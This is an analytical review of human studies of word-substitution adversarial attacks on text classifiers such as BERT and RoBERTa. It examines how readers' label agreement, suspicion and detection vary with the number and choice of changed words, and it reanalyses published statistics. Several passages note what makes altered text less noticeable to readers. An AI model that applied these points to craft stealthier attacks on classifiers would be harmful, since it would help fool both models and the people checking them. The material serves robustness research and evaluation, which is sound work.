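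Proficiency in English made little difference to label agreement, which stayed between 70.7% and 72.6%. Participants with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for those with limited proficiency. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret the higher rate as greater accuracy, but without each group's rate of false alarms on unaltered reviews, it could equally mean that the professional group was more inclined to suspect any text.

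### What changed with size

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested each measure for a linear correlation with perturbation size. Suspicion rose with size, while clarity and meaning preservation fell. Label agreement did not correlate significantly with size, and neither did detectability, whether or not readers knew how many words had changed.

Readers found that heavily changed reviews had lost more of their meaning, but the tests detected no drop in how often readers chose the original label. Both findings can hold because a review can lose much of its detail and still read as a complaint. The result suggests that a strict limit on changed words helps little if an attacker only needs readers to choose the original label, though the limit still matters if the attacker must also avoid suspicion.

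Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that perturbation size has "no impact on validity or detectability". Their test does not support a claim that strong, because a correlation that fails to reach significance may be zero or just too small to detect with their data.

### How much the size result can bear

The survey was designed to cover perturbation sizes evenly, but the answers were distributed very unevenly. Adding the published counts for the nine attacks gives these totals.

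| Perturbation rate | Judgements in part one | Judgements in parts two and three |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5% | 120 | 91 |
| 5–10% | 103 | 93 |
| 10–15% | 146 | 139 |
| 15–20% | 245 | 233 |
| 20–25% | 200 | 185 |
| 25–30% | 168 | 159 |
| 30–35% | 222 | 200 |
| 35–40% | 452 | 203 |

In part one, more than a quarter of the answers came from the highest band, while 13% came from the lowest two combined, where an attacker limited to few word changes would work. If true label agreement were 72% at every perturbation size, the measured figure for the lowest band could still fall anywhere from about 64% to 80% by chance.

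The correlation test pools all 1,656 answers, which makes small effects easier to detect. At the 1% significance level that Dyrmishi and colleagues chose, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.063 to be significant. That corresponds to a fall in label agreement of roughly nine points from the lowest band to the highest. This would be a substantial fall, since the attacks lowered agreement by 17 points overall. The test would most likely have missed a five-point fall.

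This calculation treats every answer as independent, but each participant gave several, so the real test was probably even weaker. It also assumes that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested individual answers. If they correlated the eight band averages instead, only a correlation above 0.83 would have been statistically significant.

A linear test can also miss a nonlinear relationship. The correlation could be close to zero if label agreement fell over the first few replacements and then levelled off, or if it dipped in the middle bands and then recovered.

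Pooling the attacks also makes it hard to separate the effect of size from differences between attacks. FGA and IGA, which both did well on label agreement, supplied 31% of the answers in the lower four bands and none in the upper four. If size had no effect and each attack scored its own average in every band, this change in the mix of attacks would lower label agreement from 73% in the lower half to 71% in the upper half, and raise suspicion from 58% to 62%. The mix therefore can't have hidden a fall in label agreement, but it could explain a few points of the rise in suspicion. Even that is uncertain, because FGA's low suspicion may itself result from its small changes.

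The survey's most serious limitation is that it did not randomly assign the share of words changed in each text. The heavily changed reviews are mostly those for which the model's prediction was hardest to change. A review full of strong complaints could still read as negative after many replacements, which would mask the harm done by each replacement.

Text length also varies across the bands. One changed word is more than 5% of a text with fewer than 20 words, so the lowest band contains only texts of 20 to 50 words with one or two changes. The highest band could include both a five-word text with two changes and a 50-word text with twenty. The results are for the share of changed words, and the pattern might differ for the number of changed words.

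The choice of sizes also affects the overall averages. The altered texts in part one had about 24% of their words changed on average, if each text is counted at the midpoint of its band. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed 14% of the words in Yelp reviews and 17% in short movie reviews. Because suspicion rose with the share of changed words, the overall figure of 60% is probably too high for the texts such an attack usually produces.

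Some of the printed statistics contain errors. For the difference in clarity between altered and unaltered texts, Dyrmishi and colleagues report a Z value (the difference measured in standard errors) of −412 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴², but that p-value corresponds to a Z of about 25. The comparison of the two detectability scores has a similar mismatch. The difference in clarity remains significant after the correction.

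All nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post about the survey, cautions that the survey predates the surge in large language models, whose fluent text may seem far less suspicious. The survey covers only English reviews and one task, and Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest repeating it with more formal writing, such as journalism.

### Finding changed words by chance

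The detectability result looks different once we account for guessing. Suppose k of a text's n words have been changed, and a reader who knows k picks k words at random. Each pick has a k/n chance of being a changed word, so on average the reader finds a fraction k/n of the changed words, which equals the perturbation rate. Guessing therefore scores an average of 5% when 5% of the words have changed, and 40% when 40% have.

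In a 40-word review with two changed words, a reader might recognise one and guess the other. The guess has a 1 in 39 chance of being right, so the expected score is 51%. In a 40-word review with 16 changed words, a reader might recognise only five. The reader then makes 11 guesses among the remaining 35 words, 11 of which have changed. On average, about 3.5 of those guesses are correct, which gives an expected score of 53%. The scores are nearly the same, but the first reader recognised half of the changed words and the second fewer than a third.

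In general, if r is the perturbation rate and s the share of changed words that the reader really recognises, the expected score D is

D = s + (1 − s)² r / (1 − s r).

Setting D to the survey's average of 52.38% and solving for s shows what a flat score would imply.

| Perturbation rate | Score from guessing alone | Share really recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 46% |
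| 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% |

If the score really was flat, readers recognised a smaller share of the changes in heavily altered texts, possibly because the surrounding words no longer show what the sentence originally meant. The number of recognised words still rose, from one to five in the example, and a single recognised word may be enough to make a reader suspicious.

The model assumes that readers spread their guesses evenly. They may instead favor odd words that the original reviewer wrote, which would make their guesses less successful and the true recognition rate higher than the one in the table. The scores for each band, corrected for guessing, would give a better estimate than the average used here.

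The other detectability score, 45.28%, has a different baseline because readers in part one could mark as many words as they liked. Wrong choices did not lower the score, so someone who marked every word would score 100%. Only readers who had already called the text computer-altered saw the question, whereas everyone in part two had to pick words. The two scores also come from different texts. Although the score rose overall from part one to part two, with CLARE and FGA readers found fewer of the changed words when they knew how many there were.

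### Did the analysis reverse the grammar answers?

Dyrmishi and colleagues report the counterintuitive finding that texts with grammar errors raised less suspicion than texts without them. Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts for which they had answered "yes" to the grammar question, 73.0% of those for which they had answered "no", and 63.6% of those for which they were not sure. Dyrmishi and colleagues interpret "yes" to mean that the reader had noticed errors.

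But the question printed in the questionnaire is "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so a "yes" means the reader noticed no errors. If the percentages follow that wording, readers suspected 73.0% of the texts they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they found correct, which is the pattern most people would expect.

Other results also suggest a reversal. Part three asked whether the changes had introduced errors, so a "yes" there plainly means errors. BERT-Attack had the highest rate, at 55.4%, and CLARE the lowest, at 16.4%. In part one the order is the opposite, with errors supposedly present in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts and 53.8% of CLARE's. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.91. It should be positive, because the same attacks produced the texts in both parts, even though the texts themselves were different.

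Under the published reading, readers also reported fewer errors as more words changed, while LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, found more. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who ran the checker on the texts, attribute this conflict to a difference between human and automatic judgements of grammar. If the published reading is reversed, the conflict disappears, because both readers and LanguageTool would then find more errors in heavily changed texts.

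This inference is uncertain. The wording that participants saw may have differed from the printed version. Readers may also treat small mistakes as a sign of a human writer, particularly in casual movie reviews. In part three, the share of texts with newly introduced errors did not correlate with perturbation size, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in errors in part one.

The data needed to settle the question are public. Dyrmishi (2023) released the altered texts and the answers to each part of the questionnaire in *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*. The unaltered reviews offer a simple check, provided the file keeps the original answers. If most of them have a "yes" for grammar and most garbled texts have a "no", then "yes" must mean that the text is correct.

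If the answers were reversed, the 38.9% of altered texts reported as having errors are the ones readers found correct. Based on the published suspicion rates, readers would then have found errors in about 44% and been unsure about the remaining 17%. The 44% would be close to the 40.6% of texts in which readers of part three saw newly introduced errors.

Later works have repeated the original interpretation. Dyrmishi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), repeats that perceived grammar errors are not a relevant criterion for naturalness, and *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, written for general readers, states that such errors matter less than clear meaning. An attack designer who relied on this interpretation might drop the filters that keep replacements grammatical and produce texts that readers suspect more often.

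## Label agreement: the number of changed words and the choice of words

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave 86% of TextFooler's altered reviews their original label, yet Hauser and colleagues estimated that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning of the text. Both figures can be right, because Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as failing to preserve meaning if even one replacement changed it, whereas readers who only have to choose between "positive" and "negative" can ignore considerable damage to the text.

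### When every replacement has to be right

Hauser and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge individual word replacements made by four attacks. For each attack, they collected 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, and another 100 in context, where workers saw 11 words of the original text next to the altered version, with the changed word highlighted. Workers rated whether the replacement preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

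| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Rated above 5, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", so even TextFooler's replacements passed this mild standard only about a quarter of the time. To get from single replacements to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every one of its replacements passes. They mean that the text keeps its meaning, not just its label. Their formula is

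P ≈ Σ p(i) qⁱ, summed over i = 1, 2, …, N.

P is the share of successful attacks that preserve the meaning, and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that replace exactly i words. q is the share of single replacements that preserve the meaning, and N is the largest number of words the attack may replace.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning. With two replacements the chance is 0.24², or about 6%, and with three it is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. TextFooler changes about nine words in a typical short news item, so the chance of preserving the meaning is 0.24⁹, or roughly three in a million.

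Almost all the attacks that pass must therefore have changed very few words, which is rare. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on training texts, 26% of the altered Yelp reviews and 11% of the altered news items differed from the original by only one or two words. With those shares, the formula gives a total pass rate between 1.5% and 7% for Yelp and between 0.6% and 4% for news, depending on how many of these texts had only one changed word. Hauser and colleagues themselves estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserved the meaning, compared with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

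The formula multiplies the chances as if the replacements were independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they are not, but argue that the assumption makes their estimate too generous. Most of the attacks choose their last replacement to keep the sentence as similar as possible to the original, so that replacement tends to be milder than the rest. The researchers also expect readers to be less forgiving of several changes together than of each one alone.

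But dependence can also raise the share of attacks that preserve the meaning. Suppose a quarter of texts have good synonyms for every word an attack replaces, and the rest have none. Then q would still be about 25%, but a quarter of the attacks would preserve the meaning, however many words they changed. Good replacements probably do cluster somewhat, since some sentences are easier to paraphrase than others, so the 4% could be too low. The value of q is also uncertain, because with 100 rated replacements the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 33%.

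Morris and colleagues avoided the multiplication by asking people about whole passages. People rated whether each text preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. Both averages are below 4, which supports the general conclusion but not the exact figure of 4%.

The wording of such questions has a large effect on the answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two passages "similar" just because most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. In a first trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note explaining the question and planted test pairs to catch careless answers.

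### How a label survives damaged words

An attack might turn the invented review "Clumsy plot, wooden acting, and I loved every minute" into "Clumsy conspiracy, timber acting, and I loved every memorandum." This changes three of the nine words (33%). Each replacement is based on the wrong sense of the original word, so none preserves the meaning, but most readers would still call the review positive. If the attack instead changed only "loved" to "hated", it would change 11% of the words and the sentence would still read well, but the review would be negative.

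TextFooler made both kinds of change in one sentence reproduced by Morris and colleagues. The original review said that the film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In the altered version they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" makes the phrase nonsensical but doesn't affect the praise, which disappears when "riveting" becomes "baffling".

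The invented review depends on a single word, but many reviews repeat their verdict. Imagine one with five phrases that each point to the correct label, and a reader who goes with the majority. Let d be the chance that an attack reverses any one of these phrases, independently of the others. All five phrases survive with probability (1 − d)⁵. The reader still picks the correct label if the attack reverses no more than two, which has probability

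(1 − d)⁵ + 5d(1 − d)⁴ + 10d²(1 − d)³.

| Chance of reversing each phrase | All five phrases intact | Correct label, five phrases | Correct label, one phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 99% | 90% |
| 20% | 33% | 94% | 80% |
| 40% | 8% | 68% | 60% |

With a 20% chance of reversal, two-thirds of the reviews lose part of their meaning but only 6% lose their label. Agreement falls very little at first, then quickly once reversals become common. If changing more words raises d, a study of moderately altered reviews could easily miss the effect of size on the label, which may partly explain why Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant correlation.

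The model also predicts that long texts should keep their labels better than short ones, because they have room for more cues. *LBA* allows a rough check. Besides the short movie reviews discussed above, its ten volunteers labelled altered versions of 50 long ones for each attack. The table gives each attack's average perturbation rate against BERT, the estimated number of changed words in brackets, and the share of labels that matched the original.

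| Attack | Words changed, short reviews | Label agreement, short | Words changed, long reviews | Label agreement, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 27% (5) | 62.8% | 20% (43) | 64.4% |
| LeapAttack | 17% (3) | 67.5% | 11% (23) | 86.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 17% (3) | 66.0% | 10% (21) | 88.6% |
| HQA-Attack | 16% (3) | 65.2% | 14% (30) | 88.3% |
| LBA | 12% (2) | 70.4% | 4% (8) | 90.6% |

HQA-Attack changed about ten times as many words in the long reviews as in the short ones, but volunteers chose the original label far more often for the long reviews. Agreement was also higher for long reviews when the percentage of changed words was similar. It was 88% for long reviews when HQA-Attack changed 14% of the words, compared with 70% for short reviews when LBA changed 12%. So neither the number nor the percentage of changed words reliably predicts label agreement across texts of different lengths.

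In the long reviews, agreement was nearly the same for attacks that changed 4% and 14% of the words, but it fell to 64% for HLA, which changed 20%. Because the whole drop comes from one attack, it may reflect worse word choices by HLA rather than the curve in the model, which it resembles. In the short reviews, LBA's eight-point lead over HLA could be chance, with only 50 texts each. The volunteers' results also lack a baseline of unaltered reviews, so some of the gap between short and long reviews may have existed before the attack.

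The amount of damage matters more clearly when people judge a text's content instead of choosing between two labels. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) added typing errors to prompts for language models at three levels of severity. Human checkers judged whether each prompt kept both its overall meaning and the key information needed for the task. The share of prompts that kept both fell from 88.3% at the mildest level to 76.7% and then 63.3%. Typing errors differ from synonym changes, but the experimenters chose the severity in advance, so the trend can't come from some prompts being harder to attack.

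### How small a change can reverse a label

Some researchers have deliberately made small edits that do change the correct label, to find out whether models notice.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowd workers rewrote movie reviews to reverse their sentiment. They had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another reversed a compliment by changing the claim that the world of Atlantis is fantastic to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". The researchers checked the rewritten reviews by hand and rejected about 2% of them.

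The edited passages seem to hold most of the sentiment. Kaushik and colleagues cut them out of the original reviews and trained five kinds of model on what was left. These models classified intact reviews with 49% to 60% accuracy, compared with 75% to 87% when trained on the full reviews. Guessing would give 50%. An attack could therefore alter many words in some reviews without changing the sentiment.

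Two workers edited each review separately, and the overlap between the words they changed was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. This fits the idea that a long review can be reversed in more than one way, although words picked at random by two people would also overlap less in a longer text.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts made similar edits for ten datasets. A *contrast set* is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct label. In one example, the task is to identify the order of events in the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. In another, replacing "worn" with "banned" in a question about school uniforms turns an argument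 against the proposal into one for it.

A movie review in the same collection needed much more editing. To make it positive, the editor had to change the verdict on the director's effort, the premise, the gags and the film's connection with the audience, because leaving some of these negative would have produced a mixed review.

People had little trouble with the edited texts. On movie reviews, members of Gardner and colleagues' team who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, while BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. On a reading-comprehension dataset, human scores fell further, from 95.2 to 88.4. The team set no maximum edit size and relied on experts to keep the changes small, so the results don't measure how many words it generally takes to reverse a label.

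In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) replaced a single word with its antonym and counted how often a model kept its old answer. In one example, BERT correctly judged that two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems were duplicates. When one of the questions asked about the "sameness" instead, BERT still called them duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

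Chen, Ji and Evans call such texts *obstinate* adversarial examples, because the model fails to change its answer when it should. The usual kind, where the model changes its answer when it shouldn't, they call *fickle*. Write O(x) for the label that a person would give to text x. Measuring the distance between texts gives a misleading picture whenever a text x has two altered versions a and b with

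O(a) = O(x) and O(b) ≠ O(x), but dist(x, a) > dist(x, b).

When distance is the number of changed words, a text with three replacements that preserve the label is farther from the original than a text with one antonym that reverses it. Any limit on changed words that allows the first text therefore also allows the second.

Training a model to ignore small changes can make this problem worse. Chen, Ji and Evans trained BERT on sentence pairs, randomly replacing words with near-synonyms. Synonym attacks then succeeded 11% of the time, down from 37%, but replacing a single word with its antonym left the model's answer unchanged 63% of the time, up from 57%. For RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the antonym figure rose from 56% to 67%. A training method that also taught the models to separate antonyms lowered the antonym figure to about a third, though synonym attacks then succeeded about a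 quarter of the time.

Some of the antonym cases may not be errors. In their example, changing "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" to say that the weather is bad doesn't affect whether the speaker is suggesting outdoor activities. They chose tasks where an antonym would usually change the label, but did not have people label every altered text.

In a larger screening exercise for *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) had people check the output of ordinary attacks to build a set of reliable adversarial examples for five language tasks. Software first discarded texts that failed to fool three models, and word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. Five annotators then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the set only if at least four chose the original label.

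At least half of the texts shown to annotators failed the vote. About 30% to 40% failed because too few annotators agreed, and another 20% to 30% because the annotators agreed on a different label. These figures include attacks that rewrite whole sentences, so they don't measure the effect of word substitution alone. But they suggest that keeping changes below 15% is far from enough to preserve the label.

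Wang and colleagues overstate their results when they say that around 90% of adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead annotators. The automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts, many of them only for failing to fool all three models.

### Similar numbers of changes, different words

The effect of word choice is easiest to see when attacks change about the same share of words in the same texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 people to make RoBERTa misclassify movie reviews by replacing single words while preserving meaning and grammar. The screen showed which words most influenced the model's prediction and how each change affected its confidence. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews.

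A separate group of readers rated the sentiment of the resulting texts from 1 to 5. Mozes and colleagues counted an average below 3 as negative and above 3 as positive, and left out texts that averaged exactly 3. The last column of the table covers only successful texts that kept their sentiment.

| Who chose the words | Attack success rate | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Words changed |
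|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 7.5% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 8.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 6.9% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 4.0% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 5.4% |

TextFooler changed slightly more of the text than people did but kept the sentiment far more often. BAE changed less than half as much as TextFooler but kept the sentiment less often. The share of changed words therefore does not explain these differences on its own. However, Mozes and colleagues do not report that share separately for texts that lost their sentiment, and people may have changed more words in those.

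People understand the reviews, yet they preserved the sentiment less often than TextFooler did. They were able to make harmless replacements, since the text kept its sentiment in 90% of their failed attacks, but those replacements often didn't fool the model. Many of their apparent successes may have come from changing the sentiment, in which case RoBERTa's new answer was correct. TextFooler could also test far more options, with an average of 515 queries to the model per success compared with about 11 for people. This gave it more chances to find a word that changed the model's answer but not the reader's.

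One review said it "boggles the mind" how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses that criticism, and the model's prediction switched to positive. Readers still gave the altered review an average sentiment of 1.0, the lowest possible score, presumably because the rest of it was plainly hostile. A person changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "dullest" to "simplest", and readers rated that version 1.4.

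Attacks often choose poor substitutes because of where they get their candidate words. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which has a separate list for each sense of a word, but the attack pools the lists and ignores which sense the text uses.

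Their example is a movie review that says "I highly recommend it". In this sentence, "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet offers "commend" as a synonym. In "The travel agent recommends not to travel amid the pandemic", the word means to push for something, and the synonyms are "urge" and "advocate". PWWS treats all three synonyms as equally good, so the review could become "I highly urge it". This changes the reviewer's meaning, although a reader would probably still take it as praise.

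Only 20.2% of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made were synonyms for the right sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for a wrong sense. Most of the rest were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. PWWS changed about six words per news item. If each replacement had an independent 20.2% chance of matching the right sense, all six would match in about one of every 15,000 news items.

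Chiang and Lee used software to decide which sense of a word each text used, and did not ask people to judge the replacements. WordNet's distinctions between senses can also be fine, so a synonym listed under another sense may still work in context. The 75.4% is therefore better read as the share of replacements that PWWS chose from the wrong list than as the share that ruined the text. Human ratings in Hauser and colleagues' study also suggest that PWWS's replacements often fit poorly. Workers approved of 21% of them when they saw the words alone, and only 13% when they saw them in the text.

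The other methods of finding candidates produced even fewer true synonyms. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced and looked at the first 30 candidates from each method. Candidates from the word vectors that TextFooler uses averaged 0.22 synonyms for the right sense and 1.01 for a wrong one. When BERT filled in the blank left by the original word, the averages were 0.08 and 0.36, and the candidates occasionally included an antonym. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the same word.

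Attacks depend on filters to reject bad candidates, but the usual similarity scores are poor at this. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item with random common words, the average sentence similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher. Replacing words with antonyms gave almost the same scores as replacing them with synonyms. A text can therefore pass the filter even when a replacement reverses its label.

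Stricter filters help, but they leave attacks with few replacement words. Hauser and colleagues kept the threshold of TextFooler's filter but compared each version of a text with the original instead of the previous version. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews. When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgements and added a grammar checker, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, because most of the original successes had relied on replacements that a careful editor would reject.

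Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For movie reviews, kappa was 0.20 for TextFooler's texts and 0.50 for texts from TextBugger, an attack that misspells words. Agreement was also higher for TextBugger on the other four tasks. This is probably because readers can still recognise a misspelled word, as they could with ROCKET's split words.

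### Sentiment, topic and inference

Kaushik and colleagues point out that opinions matter more than facts in sentiment analysis, while the reverse holds for natural language inference. In an inference task, the reader gets two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A review can misstate the plot of a film and keep its label, but a wrong number or place can change the answer to an inference question. In one of their examples, the first sentence describes a woman with a baby and four other children. The second sentence, "The lady has three children", contradicts the first, but replacing "three" with "many" makes it follow from the first.

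Label agreement also depends on the original label. Changing a single fact often breaks the link between a sentence and one it implies, but usually leaves unrelated sentences unrelated. For this reason, Chen, Ji and Evans left unrelated (neutral) pairs out of their antonym attacks. With pairs of questions, they attacked only duplicates, because an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into the same one. Average label agreement on these tasks therefore depends partly on how many examples of each label a study includes.

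Topic labels should be the hardest to disturb, since nearly all the names, places and technical terms in a news item relate to the same subject. *LBA* offers some support for this, using GPT-4o instead of human readers. With the smallest query allowance, HLA changed 39% of the words in short news items, and GPT-4o still assigned the original topic to 79% of the altered items, compared with 89% of unaltered items. It rated only 10% of the altered items as fully understandable. On short movie reviews, HLA changed a smaller share of the words, but GPT-4o's agreement with the original label fell by about 30 percentage points.

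The news items were about twice as long as the reviews, so length may explain part of the difference. Still, a model could recognise the topic of texts it mostly couldn't follow, and human readers can probably do the same. An attack on a topic classifier could therefore have high label agreement even if readers wouldn't believe or understand the news stories it produces.

Agreement among annotators in *Adversarial GLUE* does not follow a simple ranking of tasks. For TextFooler's texts, kappa was 0.24 and 0.32 on two inference datasets, 0.20 on movie reviews, and 0.05 on judging whether a sentence answers a question. The movie reviews were single sentences, which have fewer redundant cues than full-length reviews. People may also agree more on some tasks than on others even before any attack.

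Dyrmishi and colleagues found that label agreement stayed about the same as the number of changed words increased, but this result came only from sentiment data. It doesn't justify a loose limit on the number of changes in an inference task, where changing even one word can change the label.

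## Suspicion: how it grows with the number of changed words

Suspicion should rise with each changed word, even where label agreement barely moves, because a single odd word can be enough to make a reader suspicious. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". A reader may stop at that phrase, however ordinary the rest of the review is. Label agreement is less sensitive because a review can lose several words and still read as a complaint when the rest of it makes the same point.

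### A simple formula

Suppose that a fraction f of unaltered texts already looks suspicious, and that a reader notices each changed word with probability q. A text escapes suspicion only if it didn't look odd to begin with and the reader misses all n changes, so

suspicion after n changes = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ.

Readers in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suspected 21.4% of unaltered reviews, which gives a realistic value for f. The values of q in this table are only illustrative.

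| Changed words | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 23% | 29% | 45% |
| 5 | 29% | 54% | 87% |
| 10 | 36% | 73% | 98% |

When q is 10%, the first change adds eight percentage points and the tenth adds three, because fewer readers are left to alert.

Suspicion depends on the number of changed words, n, and the chance that readers notice each one, q. When q is small, (1 − q)ⁿ is close to e^(−nq), so suspicion depends almost entirely on the product of n and q. Five changes at a q of 2% therefore raise suspicion about as much as one change at 10%, and halving the number of changed words helps an attacker about as much as halving q.

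The formula assumes that one noticed word is enough to make a reader suspicious. But real reviews contain plenty of mistakes, and a reader may blame the first odd word on the reviewer and suspect tampering only at the second. In that case,

suspicion after n changes = 1 − (1 − f)[(1 − q)ⁿ + nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹].

With q at 10%, suspicion is then 21% after one change, 28% after five and 42% after ten, so the first few changes would raise suspicion very little.

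The formula also gives every reader the same q. Suppose instead that half the readers skim and notice nothing, while the other half notice each change with a probability of 20%. The average is still 10%, but suspicion after ten changes is 56% instead of 73%, because the skimmers never notice a change. Readers who have found one odd word may also look harder for the next. This doesn't affect the basic formula, which counts them as suspicious after the first odd word, but it would make the curve steeper for readers who need two.

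The formula also ignores the length of the text and allows changes only to increase suspicion. Both assumptions matter in the experiments.

### Which changes readers notice

*TextBugger* (2018) directly measured how often people notice a change, and is the only large study among the earlier papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed. Its attack can split a word with a space ("aw ful"), delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a character with a look-alike ("fo0lish"), or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. In the study, 297 Mechanical Turk workers were shown 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, a mixture of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They labelled the texts and marked any words that looked suspicious or inappropriate.

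The workers found 30.1% of the changes. If each change independently had that chance of alerting a reader, five changes would alert a reader 83% of the time. But the workers also found 38.0% of the original writers' own mistakes, which made up two in five of the errors they found, so a reader who notices something odd often has no reason to suspect an attacker. The workers were also looking for odd words, and people reading for content would probably find fewer.

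Labels hardly suffered. Workers gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones.

The kind of edit strongly affected how easily workers found it. They found split words most easily, then look-alike characters, then whole-word replacements. Nearly all the look-alikes they caught were zeros in place of the letter "o", and they usually missed the digit 1 in place of the letter "l". A spelling checker also did poorly on whole-word replacements, correcting fewer than 10% of them.

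Psychologists have studied how readers miss a wrong word. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah. The error became obvious when the question named Nixon instead. Moses is also an Old Testament figure, so his name fits well enough for someone reading for the gist.

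Brain recordings also support this. In *Reading Senseless Sentences*, Kutas and Hillyard (1980) found a distinctive brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that makes no sense in its sentence, such as "socks" at the end of "He spread the warm bread with socks".

This research suggests that q depends largely on how well a word fits its surroundings, and much less on whether it preserves the original meaning. An attack that uses a language model to choose words that fit could therefore escape notice while changing the meaning. A dictionary synonym such as "gargantuan" may be close in meaning but still get noticed because it sounds absurd in context.

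### Ratings of naturalness

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues also had 120 people rate how natural the original and altered film reviews sounded, from 1 to 5. Naturalness fell as the share of changed words rose, with a correlation of −0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.38 to −0.24).

Squaring the correlation gives about 0.10, so the share of changed words accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Some of the rest is noise, since each text received only three or four ratings on average. The original reviews also varied widely in naturalness, which Mozes and colleagues attribute to the reviews' informal style. Noise in the ratings weakens the correlation, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger.

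The averages for each attack in this table show what affected suspicion besides the number of changed words. A loss is the drop in average rating from the original reviews to the altered ones, counting only texts that kept their sentiment. The table has no averages for failed TextFooler and SememePSO attacks because there were too few of them.

| Who chose the words | Words changed, successful attacks | Naturalness lost | Words changed, failed attacks | Naturalness lost |
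|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.5% | 0.50 | 8.6% | 0.14 |
| Genetic algorithm | 6.9% | −0.16 | 14.0% | 0.55 |
| BAE | 4.0% | 0.20 | 9.6% | 1.30 |
| TextFooler | 8.4% | 0.67 | – | – |
| SememePSO | 5.4% | 0.17 | – | – |

BAE and the genetic algorithm both changed at least twice as many words in their failures as in their successes, and the failures lost more naturalness. Each attack draws its replacements from the same source whether it succeeds or fails, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than the overall correlation does. It is still confounded, because the attacks failed on different reviews from the ones they succeeded on. The genetic algorithm's successes have a negative loss because raters found them slightly more natural than the originals, most likely by chance.

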